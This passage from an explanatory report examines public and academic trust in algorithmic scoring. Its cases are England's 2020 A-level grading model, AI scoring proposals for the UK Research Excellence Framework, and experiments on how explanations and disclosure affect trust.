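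The next day, 39.1 per cent of England's A-level grades came out lower than the centre assessment grades, 58.7 per cent were the same and 2.2 per cent were higher. Ofqual's report emphasised that 96.4 per cent of grades were within one grade of the centre assessment grade. Of the 718,276 grades, the model had lowered about 281,000, including about 25,000 by two grades or more.

Ofqual had asked schools to keep the centre assessment grades secret until the results were out. Students could then find out what their teachers had submitted and compare it with the grade they received, whereas students normally have no second mark for comparison. If just one in a hundred of the largest reductions had reached a journalist, the press would have had about 250 cases.

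Few of these cases were proven errors. Since the centre assessment grades were too high overall, many students whose grades the model lowered would have done worse in an exam than their teachers predicted, but nobody could tell which students those were. Officials defended the national totals with some justification. Among students taking three A-levels, about 12.2 per cent got three As or better, compared with 11.5 per cent in 2019 and 12.0 per cent in 2017. These totals did not help students find out whether their own grades were right.

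The government defended the results for four days. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, called them robust and dependable. Hundreds of students protested, parents lobbied their MPs, and some campaigners threatened legal action. On 15 August, Ofqual published rules for using mock results in appeals and withdrew them the same evening. On 17 August, it announced that students would receive their centre assessment grades. GCSE results were due three days later, so those students never received a grade from the model that was lower than their centre assessment grade.

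Scotland's example probably made England's position harder to maintain, because students had seen that protest could work and ministers had seen another government choose higher grades over a longer dispute. The two models were also similar enough for people in England to treat Scotland's results as a warning about their own.

### The grades students finally received

Under the final rule, each student in England received the higher of the centre assessment grade and the model's grade, which for most was the centre assessment grade. At least 37.7 per cent of A-level grades must therefore have been an A or better, up from 25.2 per cent the year before. Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021) estimated in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* that centre assessment grades at both GCSE and A-level were on average about half a grade higher than earlier years' results.

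Replacing the model's grades with centre assessment grades made results much less accurate in aggregate, if earlier results are a fair guide to how the 2020 students would have done. The effect on individual accuracy is harder to judge. In Ofqual's test, the model's mathematics predictions were wrong by one grade for 35.5 per cent of students and by two or more for 3.9 per cent, an average error of at least 0.43 grades. If centre assessment grades were half a grade too high on average, their average error must have been at least half a grade. On these figures, the model may have been slightly more accurate for individuals too, though its test had the benefit of perfect rankings. There is no good evidence that the reversal made students' grades more accurate, but it left hardly anyone with a reason to contest them.

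Independent schools still had an advantage after the reversal. Stratton and colleagues found that grades decided by teachers rose slightly more there than elsewhere, but that the overall patterns were very similar to those of earlier years. At A-level, all the student and school characteristics they studied, apart from earlier exam results, together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in grades.

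### Wrong predictions and a rule people rejected

Some students objected because they thought the model had predicted the wrong grade. Others objected to deciding anyone's grade from the results of older students at the same school. The student in the invented class of 20 could make both complaints, but the first is weaker. On the national figures, a student in the top GCSE band had a 36.1 per cent chance of an A*, so refusing it would have matched the exam result nearly two times out of three. But the student would have had that chance in an exam and had none under the model.

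BBC Science Focus' *A level results* also says that many of the protesters might have been just as disappointed by a real exam, but that it would have given them a chance to prove themselves. A more accurate model would not have answered this complaint, because even one that predicted every exam result perfectly would have decided students' grades without using any work they had done for that purpose.

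The choice of goal was another reason to object to the rule. Jones and Safak argued that the model put avoiding grade inflation and getting the right results for each school ahead of fairness and accuracy for individuals. They regarded this as a political choice that the public should have had the chance to debate before August. Ofqual argued that standardisation was mainly a way of being fair to students, because some schools had been more generous than others, and without it a student at a cautious school would lose out to one at an optimistic school. This was a real problem, and the reversal did not solve it.

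The two sides also used different comparisons to argue about poorer students. Critics compared the model's grades with the teachers' and found larger reductions for students from poorer backgrounds. According to BERA, Ofqual's deputy chief regulator, Michelle Meadows, confirmed this but explained that teachers had been more generous to those students. Ofqual compared the model's grades with earlier years' exam results and found that the gaps between groups had not widened. Both findings can be true. Suppose that one group usually gets 20 per cent As and its teachers predict 35 per cent, while another usually gets 40 per cent and its teachers predict 50. A model that restores the usual results takes 15 points from the first group and 10 from the second, but leaves the gap at its usual 20 points. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*,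 a review of how the four exam bodies designed and explained their models, describes the belief that poorer students had lost out as a key cause of public dissatisfaction.

Data protection regulators also disagreed about treating people as members of a school. Ofqual maintained that it was profiling schools, not individuals, and the UK's Information Commissioner accepted this. Norway's regulator took a stricter view of the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification whose organisers had also used schools' past results that summer. It told the organisers it intended to order them to correct the grades, because it considered awarding them a form of profiling and the results unfair and inaccurate. Jones and Safak saw the contrast as a sign that the law needed to be clearer.

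### Who got the blame

On 26 August, Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that their grades had almost been "derailed by a mutant algorithm". The model had done more or less what ministers asked for, although "mutant" suggests that it had changed into something its makers never intended. It had kept national results close to those of earlier years, and its treatment of strong students at weak schools followed directly from the published formula.

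Several commentators rejected the idea that an algorithm could be at fault. The Institute for Government's *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm fiasco* and Luckin's (2020) *Don't blame an algorithm* both held humans responsible. That responsibility could fall on ministers, who had chosen to limit grade inflation, or on Ofqual, which had chosen the model and told ministers it would work. Jo-Anne Baird, an academic who advised Ofqual, said publicly that the regulator had been directed to control grade inflation and that the model was the best possible within those limits. By 17 August, Ofqual was reportedly warning ministers not to make it a scapegoat.

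Ofqual was partly to blame. One exam board had warned that the model was producing rogue results, but BERA reports that Ofqual assured Williamson's department that appeals would correct them. *A-level results* (Elbanna and Engesmo, 2020) notes that Williamson later acknowledged "significant inconsistencies" in the grading process. Ofqual's head resigned on 25 August and the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education left soon afterwards, but Williamson kept his job for another year.

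In *The algorithm will screw you*, Heaton, Nichele and colleagues (2023) examined the grammar of 18,239 tweets about the A-level algorithm to see who or what people described as doing things to students. People variously presented the algorithm, the government and Ofqual as responsible, and rarely blamed the students. The researchers also argued that the wide range of grammatical constructions obscured who was to blame. Someone who writes that "the algorithm" lowered a grade, or that a grade "was lowered", may well be angry with ministers without naming them.

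The study is good evidence that public anger extended beyond the software. But people who tweeted about the results were not a representative sample of the public, and counting sentences does not measure how many people lost trust in Ofqual or how much trust they lost. The protesters' best-known chant, "Fuck the algorithm", is similarly ambiguous evidence of lost trust. Kolkman (2020), in *F**k the algorithm?*, saw the protesters as a "critical audience" that could do more to counter algorithmic bias than technical attempts to make algorithms explainable. On this view, their distrust was a form of scrutiny, and a public body should want such an audience before it uses a model on everyone.

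In the experiment by Renier and colleagues, people were readier to drop an erring algorithm than to sack an erring employee, but they stayed just as willing to use the imaginary company. Events in England in 2020 were only partly similar. The model was also dropped first, but many people went on to blame the institutions that had chosen and defended it. Those institutions had insisted for four days that the grades were sound, while the company in the experiment had no opportunity to defend its algorithm.

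### What the polls can show

Soon after the reversal, YouGov polled about 2,000 UK adults for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. Fifty-three per cent did not trust any organisation to use algorithms to make decisions about them. Only 7 per cent trusted the education sector to do so, compared with 17 per cent for the National Health Service.

These figures are low, but they do not show that trust fell, because the poll had no comparable result from before August. Many people may already have distrusted algorithms in education, or never thought about them. The exams may not explain all of the distrust, since the figure for the NHS, which had nothing to do with them, was also very low at 17 per cent. The question was about the use of algorithms, not trust in institutions, and someone could refuse to let an exam board use an algorithm and still trust it to mark papers.

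To test convincingly whether distrust spread from the grades to the institutions, pollsters would have needed to ask the same questions about Ofqual, the exam boards and the government in 2019, in late August 2020 and again a year or two later. They would also have needed a comparison to separate the effect of the grades from everything else that happened during the pandemic, since confidence in the government could have fallen that summer for many reasons. One poll taken just after the reversal cannot show how much of the distrust was new or how long it lasted.

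### From one algorithm to others

More than half of the respondents to the BCS poll distrusted every organisation, although the exam models had nothing to do with hospitals or banks. Algorithmic transference could explain this, but so could a general suspicion of algorithms that people had held for years.

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. Participants read that either an algorithm or a person had made a mistake in a public service, such as allocating benefits. They then judged how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to fail too. They generalized from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm more readily than from one person's failure to another person.

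The researchers attribute this to people seeing algorithms as more alike than humans. People therefore treat one algorithm's failure as evidence about the others, but infer little about other officials from one official's mistake. If this explanation is right, an exam body would get less credit for replacing a discredited model with a completely different one than for replacing a careless examiner.

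These experiments are closer to the events of 2020 than the forecasting experiments are, because they concern government services and include a second decision-maker. But they measured expectations about another algorithm or person, not distrust of the institution itself. Participants also read about the failures rather than suffering them, and no prime minister or regulator had assured them beforehand that all was well.

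Some of the spread of distrust in 2020 was reasonable, because the models were alike. All four UK nations combined teachers' judgements or rankings with the past results of students, their schools or both. After the outcry over Scotland's grades, students in England had good reason to expect trouble from a similar model nine days later. It would be less reasonable to reject software that marks an essay by analysing its text, because Ofqual's model didn't analyse any of the students' work. The REF software tested by Thelwall and colleagues fell between these cases. It relied partly on the journal and the authors' track record, so it could have underrated an excellent article in an obscure journal, much as Ofqual's model could underrate an excellent student at a weak school.

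### Trusting teachers in 2021

In January 2021, the pandemic forced ministers to cancel exams again. Announcing the new arrangements, Williamson said, "This year, we will put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms." The Office for Statistics Regulation quoted this to illustrate its fear that a possible backlash would deter public bodies from using statistical models, even where they could help.

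His promise made the choice sound simpler than it was. The 2020 model had used teachers' rankings and, for small groups, their grades as well. Teachers, in turn, had used statistics. Ofqual had given schools guidance on checking their centre assessment grades against their own past results, so a school's history could influence a student's grade even without a model. The main difference was who had the final say, and that seems to have mattered a great deal to the public. REF panel members reacted similarly when Thelwall and colleagues asked them about AI, accepting predictions far more readily as advice than as decisions.

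The promise also did not address Ofqual's reason for wanting a model. Teachers at some schools had graded more generously than those at others in 2020, and trusting teachers instead of the model did not change that. Ministers had given up their own aim of keeping grades close to those of earlier years.

Exams returned in 2022, and exam boards resumed their long-standing use of statistical predictions to help set grade boundaries. The predictions take account of how each year's students did in earlier exams. They affect the number of high grades nationally, but each student's marks depend on what they wrote in the exam, and no school has a fixed allowance of grades.

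## How academics respond to algorithmic scoring of research

In May and June 2022, Thelwall and colleagues asked former Research Excellence Framework (REF) panel members whether software could take over some of the scoring in a future round. Most preferred to keep making the decisions themselves. University staff surveyed three years later about newer AI were even more hostile.

### Why academics differ from other people being assessed

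An academic can read a disputed paper and form an opinion of it, but the students of 2020 could not do this with exams that nobody had sat. One focus group participant thought some panel members might need only 10 minutes to score an article. Academics should therefore be good at spotting an absurd score near their own specialism, at least, but they are less reliable further from it. Different criteria partly explain the 54 per cent agreement between different units of assessment, but Thelwall and colleagues also thought that some panel members could not properly assess work from other specialisms within their own unit, as when a social psychologist reads neuroscience. Authors are also rarely neutral about their own papers, so an expert's confident complaint about a score may still be wrong.

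Academics also serve on the review panels, where software could save them a summer of reading but could also take over a job that gives them standing in their field. Some may simply prefer their own judgement to a model's, as many participants did in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. But they also know from experience how much a score can depend on details that an abstract leaves out. Their opposition alone isn't evidence of which of these matters more.

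REF panels don't explain the scores they give individual articles, so authors wouldn't lose any explanation if software scored the articles without giving reasons. Thelwall and colleagues suspected that authors might still worry more about the software, because they trust people more to be unbiased and avoid mistakes.

### The 2022 focus groups

The researchers held the groups online to make it easier for a wide range of people to take part, and gave participants brief summaries of the findings. There were four options for using the software. It could decide a fixed share of the scores, or it could decide only those it was likely to get right, with panels doing either a second round of reading or several rounds of active learning. In the fourth option, panels would score everything, receive the predictions once they had reliable scores for at least half the articles, and decide how to use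 them.

Two participants recommended active learning and one recommended using no AI. The rest wanted some version of a system in which the software only advises.

Participants suggested many uses for the software's advice. It could break ties, point out borderline articles that need another reader, or help panel members apply the same standard. In units where three people had read some articles, it could replace the third reader. Two participants suggested using it for interdisciplinary work instead of asking another subject's panel for an opinion, which had sometimes caused delays and extra work in 2021. Some would have let the software replace one of an article's two human readers, as long as the total number of panel members did not fall. A more controversial suggestion was to offer the software to universities to help them choose what to submit.

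Panel chairs seemed to object most strongly to the options with several rounds, largely for practical reasons. Matching articles to readers takes a lot of time, and members want their whole allocation at the start so they can plan their summer around it. If the software chose the next batch, it might pick too many articles for one specialist and too few for another. Early scores also needed a lot of calibration. In at least two units, reviewers rarely used the extremes of the scale at first, so the software would have been trained on marks that the panel later changed.

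Even the advisory option had drawbacks. Predictions would arrive halfway through the assessment, so reviewers would score the early articles without them. A chair could hold back borderline articles until the predictions arrived, but this would create significant extra work. One participant thought the benefit did not justify the administration.

### Why 85 per cent seemed too low

Participants said 85 per cent accuracy seemed too low, and that they could consider letting software decide scores only if it were more accurate. They did not agree on what figure would be enough. In one unit, where panel members had agreed with each other to a "surprisingly high" degree, participants suggested that 90 or even 95 per cent might be needed.

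The researchers based their standard on a rough estimate of how often panel members agreed with each other. A panel that believed its own members agreed more often than that had little reason to accept the standard. Panel members also discuss an article with a colleague before settling its score, so they have a chance to catch a mistake that would go unnoticed if only software scored the article.

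Participants were especially worried about small submissions, where one or two errors could have a large influence on rankings. Simple probability supports them. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong score among n articles is

1 − accuracyⁿ.

The table applies this to a department with ten articles, first if the software scores all ten and then if it scores only two.

| Accuracy | Chance of an error if software scores ten | Chance of an error if software scores two |
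|---:|---:|---:|
| 85% | 80% | 28% |
| 90% | 65% | 19% |
| 95% | 40% | 10% |

Suppose five of a small department's ten articles deserve four stars and five deserve three. If the software marks one four-star article down to three, the department's average falls from 3.5 to 3.4 and the funding value of its articles falls by 12 per cent. In a department of 400 articles with the same mix, one such error would lower the average by 0.0025 stars and the value by 0.3 per cent. The large department would have more errors, but some would cancel each other out.

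If the required accuracy had been raised to 95 per cent, the software could have scored only 582 articles without active learning. In 2022, the accuracy that might have satisfied panel members was therefore too high for the software to save them much work.

Participants also predicted that universities would not accept changes in rank caused by AI. One thought this would depend partly on how much risk vice-chancellors and other senior figures were willing to take.

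Thelwall and colleagues thought it reasonable to let software decide some scores if the amount of error was known and measurable, and if those being assessed generally accepted it. They could estimate the error, but their focus groups suggest that academics would not have accepted it.

### Objections to journals and citations as evidence

Some academics objected to the evidence the 2022 software used to make its predictions, which included the journal's name and citation rate. Many academics reject such measures, above all the journal impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. UK Research and Innovation has signed the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which opposes such measures, and REF panel members are told to ignore impact factors.

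Thelwall and colleagues considered their software compatible with the declaration because it combined a more robust journal measure with many facts about the article itself. Some participants disagreed, saying that including anything like an impact factor would contradict what the REF had repeatedly told panels and would be a step backwards when universities were trying to rely less on journals.

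Both sides could find support in the data. When the funding body's statisticians compared REF 2014 scores with journals' citation rates, the correlation was 0.67 in economics and 0.52 in clinical medicine, but −0.07 in art and design. A journal's citation rate can therefore help predict an article's score in some subjects but not in others. In the 2021 data, no journal with more than 50 submitted articles had the same score for all of them, so even in subjects where the correlation is high, scoring articles by their journal would get some of them wrong.

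Participants also worried about how universities would respond to the software. Managers might prefer articles with very long author lists, encourage researchers to cite themselves, or have them invite foreign co-authors unnecessarily. Thelwall and colleagues thought this unlikely if the software decided only a small minority of scores, since trying to influence its inputs would rarely be worthwhile. Some participants expected universities to react to even a weak signal, so they thought the advisory option was risky too. They also valued the REF's ability to find excellent work in unexpected places, and feared that software trained on citations and reputations would reinforce existing hierarchies.

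Italy's research assessment has used citations and journal impact factors alongside peer review. Thelwall and colleagues, citing Bonaccorsi (2020), report that an expert group recommended dropping the impact factors because they lacked transparency and because the way they were adjusted for differences between fields did not fit the Italian context. The adjustment matters because a journal averaging four citations per article looks strong in a field that averages two and weak in one that averages eight.

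Using peer review alongside the measures did not settle the dispute in Italy. The two reasons concern how the measure works, not a particular paper with an absurd score. UK academics could likewise reject an AI system without ever seeing it make a mistake, because they cannot inspect it or because they think it does not suit their subject.

Language models can score an article without being told its journal or citations, which removes the most obvious conflict with DORA. But in *Before we automate REF there are three issues we need to talk about*, Gadd and Parsons asked how the sector would prevent automated tools from bringing back "metrics-by-stealth". A model could, for example, favour the writing style of prestigious journals, as the 2022 software seems to have done.

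### The REF-AI study of 2025

Research England funded a national study of generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in universities' preparations for REF 2029. Richard Watermeyer of the University of Bristol led it, with Lawrie Phipps, Tom Crick and Rodolfo Benites. Their report, *REF-AI. Exploring the potential of generative AI for REF2029*, came out on 1 December 2025.

The University of Bristol's *REF-AI project* drew on focus groups with academic and professional staff, interviews with senior managers, a review of universities' policies and an online survey. It covered 16 institutions, and the interviewees included 16 pro vice-chancellors, the senior academics who help run a university. Nearly 400 academics and professional services staff answered the survey, which asked how they felt about using generative AI for different parts of REF 2029.

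The University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector assess its research* puts strong opposition to AI in research assessment at 54 to 75 per cent, depending on how it is used. The table adds figures from Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025).

| Proposed use of generative AI | Response |
|---|---|
| Helping universities assess their own outputs internally | Two-thirds strongly disagreed |
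| Use by REF panels in assessing outputs | Three-quarters strongly disagreed |
| Helping REF panels assess impact case studies | 86% disagreed |
| Helping universities develop impact case studies | 23% were in favour, the highest support for any use |

The 86 per cent figure is higher than the 54 to 75 per cent range, presumably because it includes people who disagreed less strongly. It does not show that respondents objected more to AI for case studies than for outputs.

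Answers to the 2025 survey look much more hostile than those of 2022, when most focus group participants accepted predictions as advice, but academics had not necessarily hardened their views. The 2022 focus groups involved a small number of panel members, who heard how one system worked and discussed limited ways of using it. The 2025 survey reached a broader group and asked about a different technology, for an assessment round that was already approaching.

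The University of Bristol reports that opposition came mainly from the arts, humanities and social sciences, and from people who did not use generative AI. Professional services staff tended to be much more enthusiastic. The survey's published totals combine them with academics, so opposition among academics alone was probably higher.

Scholars in the arts and humanities had good reason to reject the 2022 software, because its predictions in those fields were hardly better than guessing. That reason applies less to language models, since ChatGPT's scores had at least a weak positive relationship with departmental results in almost every subject. These scholars may object mainly to handing over interpretation, or they may have less experience of the tools, and the survey's pattern fits either explanation.

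Senior managers were divided over generative AI. One pro vice-chancellor called it the future, and another thought that "to put our heads in the sand" would be limiting. Others distrusted the tools or wondered whether universities were in an AI bubble.

Some universities were already using generative AI to review and score their own research, and others were using it to gather evidence of impact. Earney wrote in *Generative AI and the REF* that most of this use was happening quietly. An academic may therefore first see an AI score for their own paper when their university is choosing what to submit to the REF.

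### Criticism of the sample

Gadd and Parsons pointed out that half of the interviewees came from the Russell Group, an association of large research-intensive universities that makes up only about 15 per cent of the institutions submitting to the REF. This matters because experiments with AI were concentrated in richer universities. Russell Group universities employ far more than 15 per cent of UK researchers, so the imbalance is smaller by headcount. The criticism applies to the interviews, not the survey.

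Gadd and Parsons also noted that all four members of the research team were men, three of them senior and white, and argued that this could affect how the study approached bias and fairness. The team had found that interviewees seldom mentioned DORA or similar initiatives. The two critics suggested that this might reflect how the team designed or ran the interviews. People who were not asked about DORA may still care about it.

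One reader commenting on the Times Higher Education article asked how the nearly 400 survey respondents were selected and whether they already worked on the REF, which would give them an interest in keeping it as it was. Another wondered how many would support AI if it might save them from redundancy. The comments raise fair questions about who answered and which trade-offs the respondents had in mind, but they aren't evidence of what academics in general think.

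The survey could overstate opposition if strong opponents were more likely to respond. Three-quarters of respondents strongly opposed panels using AI to assess outputs. If strong opponents were a minority of all staff, they must have been more than three times as likely to respond as everyone else, which is possible but would be a large difference. For the least unpopular use, which 54 per cent strongly opposed, being about 17 per cent more likely to respond would be enough. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence of widespread opposition to AI on the panels, but weaker evidence that most staff strongly oppose every use.

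Accounts also differ on which universities are keenest on AI. The University of Bristol quotes Watermeyer as saying that staff at post-92 institutions, mostly former polytechnics with less to spend on the REF, were more enthusiastic. Gadd and Parsons read the report as showing that larger, richer universities were more open to AI. Both may be right, because staff at poorer universities could want help that their employers cannot afford to develop.

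### The case for AI scoring, and the replies

REF 2021 cost an estimated £471 million, or about £3 million per participating institution, and REF 2029 will probably cost more. HEPI's *Pause for REFlection* argued that universities' severe financial difficulties could make AI more attractive. It also insisted that universities should make that decision themselves and not leave it to a few dominant technology companies.

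One reply is that the REF costs little compared with the funding its results inform. That funding is £2 billion a year, so over seven years the REF's £471 million cost is about 3.4 per cent of it. Scoring by software would also save only part of the cost, because universities would still have to choose outputs and write case studies.

The savings available in 2022 were tiny. Thelwall and colleagues estimated that active learning would save the equivalent of the time that 25 of the 1,000 panel members spent on journal articles. If two people read each of the 3,688 articles for 10 minutes, the saving is

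3,688 × 2 × 10 / 60 ≈ 1,230 hours,

or a little over an hour for each panel member. If they read for an hour, it is still only about seven hours each. A language model that scored every article would save far more, but would also make far more of the decisions that academics want to keep.

Software can apply one method consistently to every university's articles, and Watermeyer thought generative AI could help create "a more efficient and equitable playing field". Opponents can reply that a consistent method may be consistently unfair to unusual work. Thelwall and colleagues explained that their software had this problem because it learned from patterns, and exceptions are too rare to form one. A language model can draw on much more knowledge, but it can still be systematically biased towards certain topics.

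Most interviewees in the REF-AI study warned that without a standard tool, using AI to prepare for the assessment would put poorer universities at a disadvantage. The team therefore recommended a shared, high-quality platform. This would give all universities access to the same help, but any mistakes in the model would affect all their choices in the same direction.

Some REF-AI participants welcomed help with tedious work, especially the heavy load of reading that universities give staff when choosing outputs. Panel members would presumably welcome help too. The REF-AI report recommended that a person verify assessments so that the final judgement rested on human expertise.

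Gadd and Parsons replied that if academics moved from reading papers closely to overseeing a machine, by the 2030s or 2040s too few people might have this expertise to check its work. Nicholas Caldwell, a computer scientist who commented on their article, expected problems sooner. He thought reviewers who saw a suggested grade would probably grade closer to it, and those who had not read the paper properly would not notice fabrications in the model's output.

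The human check is hard to combine with large time savings. A panel member who reads the whole paper before seeing the AI's score checks the score properly but saves no time, while one who reads only a summary saves time but may miss what the summary left out. Checking a random tenth of the articles would save most of the reading and give a good estimate of the error rate, but it would leave about nine-tenths of the errors uncorrected.

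A contributor to Times Higher Education's *Could generative AI improve the REF?* rejected AI scoring altogether, arguing that grading research relies on "ineliminably human judgement". Evidence that an AI agreed with panels 95 per cent of the time would not persuade someone who holds this view, though it might persuade someone worried mainly about mistakes.

### The rules for REF 2029

The final guidance, which REF 2029 (2026) announced on 11 November 2026 together with the panel criteria, bans panellists from using AI to judge quality. The REF still allows some panels to use citation data. According to Roberts, Main Panels A and B, which cover medicine, life sciences, physical sciences, engineering and mathematics, will use these data in different ways. One social science sub-panel will also use them, but the arts and humanities will not.

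The European Research Council, which funds research across Europe, has set similar limits and explains them in *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026). Reviewers may use AI to polish the language of a review or to look up a topic, but they may not rely on it to understand or evaluate a proposal for them, or send a confidential proposal to an outside AI system. Running a model on their own computer solves the confidentiality problem, but they still may not use it to judge a proposal or to summarise one they have not read in full. The council regards judging scientific merit as a human responsibility, so it would not allow these uses even if the model were more accurate.

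The REF's ban may be difficult to enforce. Salmon reports that Watermeyer and James Wilsdon, of the Research on Research Institute, were among the speakers who doubted in December 2026 that it would last. The REF-AI study had already found that people expected panellists to use generative AI. If a panellist did so secretly, the university would be unlikely to find out, because it never sees the scores of individual articles.

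Research England has not ruled out AI for later rounds. When the REF-AI report appeared, Research England's director of research, Steven Hill, called the findings "both a caution and a call to action". A year later, Times Higher Education reported, Catriona Firth warned that the "social acceptability" of AI tools in the next REF would be "a large challenge". Work on the exercise after 2029 is due to begin very soon. Christopher Smith, Research England's incoming executive chair, called thinking about future assessment a "critical priority" but said it would be a disaster if this undermined the current round.

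### Opinions given before seeing a wrong score

Firth's condition is that any radically new method must be widely perceived as robust, but neither UK study tested how a visible error affects that perception. Neither showed academics a real paper with a plainly wrong AI score and then measured how much they trusted the software or the REF. The 2022 participants responded to summaries of how the software performed, and the 2025 respondents gave opinions about possible uses of AI, so both studies are evidence of what academics thought before seeing such an error.

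Academics who already expect AI to fail might lose little further confidence in the tool after seeing a wrong score, but become angrier with Research England for using it. Others might be reassured if they saw one bad score among many sensible ones. Some focus group participants thought panel members might gain confidence in the software by working with it.

A trial could separate these effects. Specialists would first read a set of published articles and agree on scores. The researchers would then randomly assign other academics from the same field to three groups. The first would see sensible AI scores, the second would see the same scores with one obvious error, and the third would see the same scores and error attributed to a human panel. Everyone would then say how far they trusted the scoring method and the funding body, and whether they would accept their own department's results from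 that method. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the error reduced trust and acceptance, and comparing the last two would show whether it mattered that the error came from AI.

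## What institutions disclose before and with the scores

The panel members in the 2022 focus groups knew how well the software performed before they gave their opinions. People who receive algorithmic scores often know much less, and some do not know that software was involved.

An institution that scores people with an algorithm can tell them that it does so, how the algorithm works, how often it makes mistakes, and how uncertain a particular score is. Many organisations call all of this "transparency", but an institution can disclose one of these things without disclosing the others.

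### Four disclosures for one test

Suppose an exam authority gives a writing test to 40,000 pupils. Software marks the essays out of 20, with a pass mark of 12, and examiners also mark some of the essays. The authority could make the following statements.

| Subject | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Use of an algorithm | Software gave every essay its first mark. An examiner also marked your essay if the software gave it 11 or 12, or had low confidence in its mark. |
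| How it works | The software learned from 20,000 essays that examiners had marked. It uses only the words of your essay and does not know your name, your school or your earlier results. |
| How often it errs | We compared the software with examiners on 2,000 random essays. They gave the same mark to 45 per cent of them and were within one mark of each other on 85 per cent. |
| Uncertainty of this score | Your mark is 13. For an essay like yours, nine in ten examiners would give between 11 and 15. About one in six would fail it. |

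The statement about errors describes an average, which can hide large differences between essays. If the software scores within one mark of examiners on 88 per cent of ordinary essays and 58 per cent of unusual ones, and a tenth of essays are unusual, the overall figure is still 85 per cent. A pupil who wrote an unusual essay would learn about the extra risk only from the last statement.

That statement is also the hardest to get right. An authority could base it on prediction probabilities, but these can be too high, as the REF software's sometimes were. A pupil might then be told that a badly wrong mark was almost certainly correct.

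A statement about how the algorithm works can also provoke objections to the rule itself, as an honest one would have done in 2020.

### Explaining a disappointing grade

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested explanations on people who had just received a real grade. The 103 participants were taking an online course in which students graded each other's essays. Software then adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, lenient and inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned people to see different amounts of information with their grade:

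- 39 people read only that this was the grade they had received from their peers.
- 34 people read that a statistical procedure had adjusted their peers' grades for bias and accuracy.
- 30 people read the same explanation and also saw each peer's original grade and how the software had arrived at the final one.

Participants had already graded their own essays. Kizilcec counted them as disappointed if they had given themselves a grade more than two points above the one they received. Participants then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. The table shows the average of these ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

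| Information with the grade | Disappointed | Not disappointed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Explanation and peers' grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed people trusted the grading as much as everyone else did when they saw only the explanation. When they also saw their peers' grades, they again trusted it less than others did. The amount of information made no clear difference to trust among people who had received roughly the grade they expected.

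The study is small, with each average based on about 17 people. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but on a rough calculation the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 could be due to chance. The fall from 3.72 to 2.77 is somewhat better supported. The study also covered only one online course, and participants risked a course certificate, not a university place.

Kizilcec suggests that the extra detail may have backfired because it confused people, who reported understanding the grading less well than those who saw only the explanation. Or it may have drawn their attention from the fairness of the procedure back to the disappointing result.

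Students who saw the individual peer grades may also have learned how imprecise their scores were. Suppose three peers gave an essay 9, 6 and 3 points. The average is 6, but the grades have a standard deviation of 3, so the standard error of the average is 3/√3, or about 1.7 points. A student who sees only the 6 could easily think it more precise than that, and seeing all three grades gives the student a good reason to trust it less.

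The short explanation was also partly an argument for the procedure, since it told people that the software corrected for easy and harsh graders. Kizilcec thinks this may have been necessary for the positive response. The message with no explanation was misleading because it presented a software-adjusted grade as the one peers had given.

Explaining an algorithm in detail can also disappoint people who expected something more sophisticated. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants received identical advice from algorithms that differed in complexity and transparency. People who thought an algorithm too simple for the task used its advice less, but thinking it too complex had no significant effect. Ofqual's 2020 model could have provoked the same reaction, since many students would have expected it to do more than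 adjust their school's past results.

### Access to the algorithm and reasons for the decision

A public body can publish an algorithm's code without explaining why a decision went against someone, so Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested access and explanation separately. Participants read about either a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more.

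Explanations affected trust more than access did. They also partly affected trust in the human decision-maker, which is closer to institutional trust than what most experiments on algorithm aversion measured. But the effects were inconsistent across the two scenarios, so the results are a weak guide to a third setting such as exams.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the study in China. FORRT's database of replications records the outcome as mixed. Explanations again raised trust, but access also affected trust.

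Access can help people who never look at the code, because it lets experts check the algorithm for them. In 2020, few students could have worked out from the technical documents that small classes would receive more generous grades, but a statistician could have done so and told a journalist. Critics could also have found faults sooner, so access could have raised or lowered trust depending on what they found.

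*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) describes two representative survey experiments with a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use. In the first, with 717 people, the researchers explained the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, or both. All three explanations raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, tested explanations that told people exactly what to do to get the result they wanted. The researchers concluded that any form of explanation strengthens trust.

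This differs from Kizilcec's result, perhaps because few participants had reason to be disappointed, or because a combined explanation is not the same as a list of conflicting grades. It is also slightly worrying, because if any explanation raises trust, a plausible explanation of a bad recommendation may raise it too. Language models make this a practical problem for marking, since they can write fluent reasons for a wrong score as easily as for a right one.

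### Published accuracy and experience

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether people believe a published accuracy figure once they have seen the model at work. Their participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The first experiment, with 1,994 people, had four steps:

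1. Some participants read that the model had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of the time on earlier data. Others received no figure.
2. For each of 20 dates, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their own.
3. A feedback screen showed how often they and the model had been right. The model's score was always 80 per cent.
4. They repeated the task with 20 more dates.

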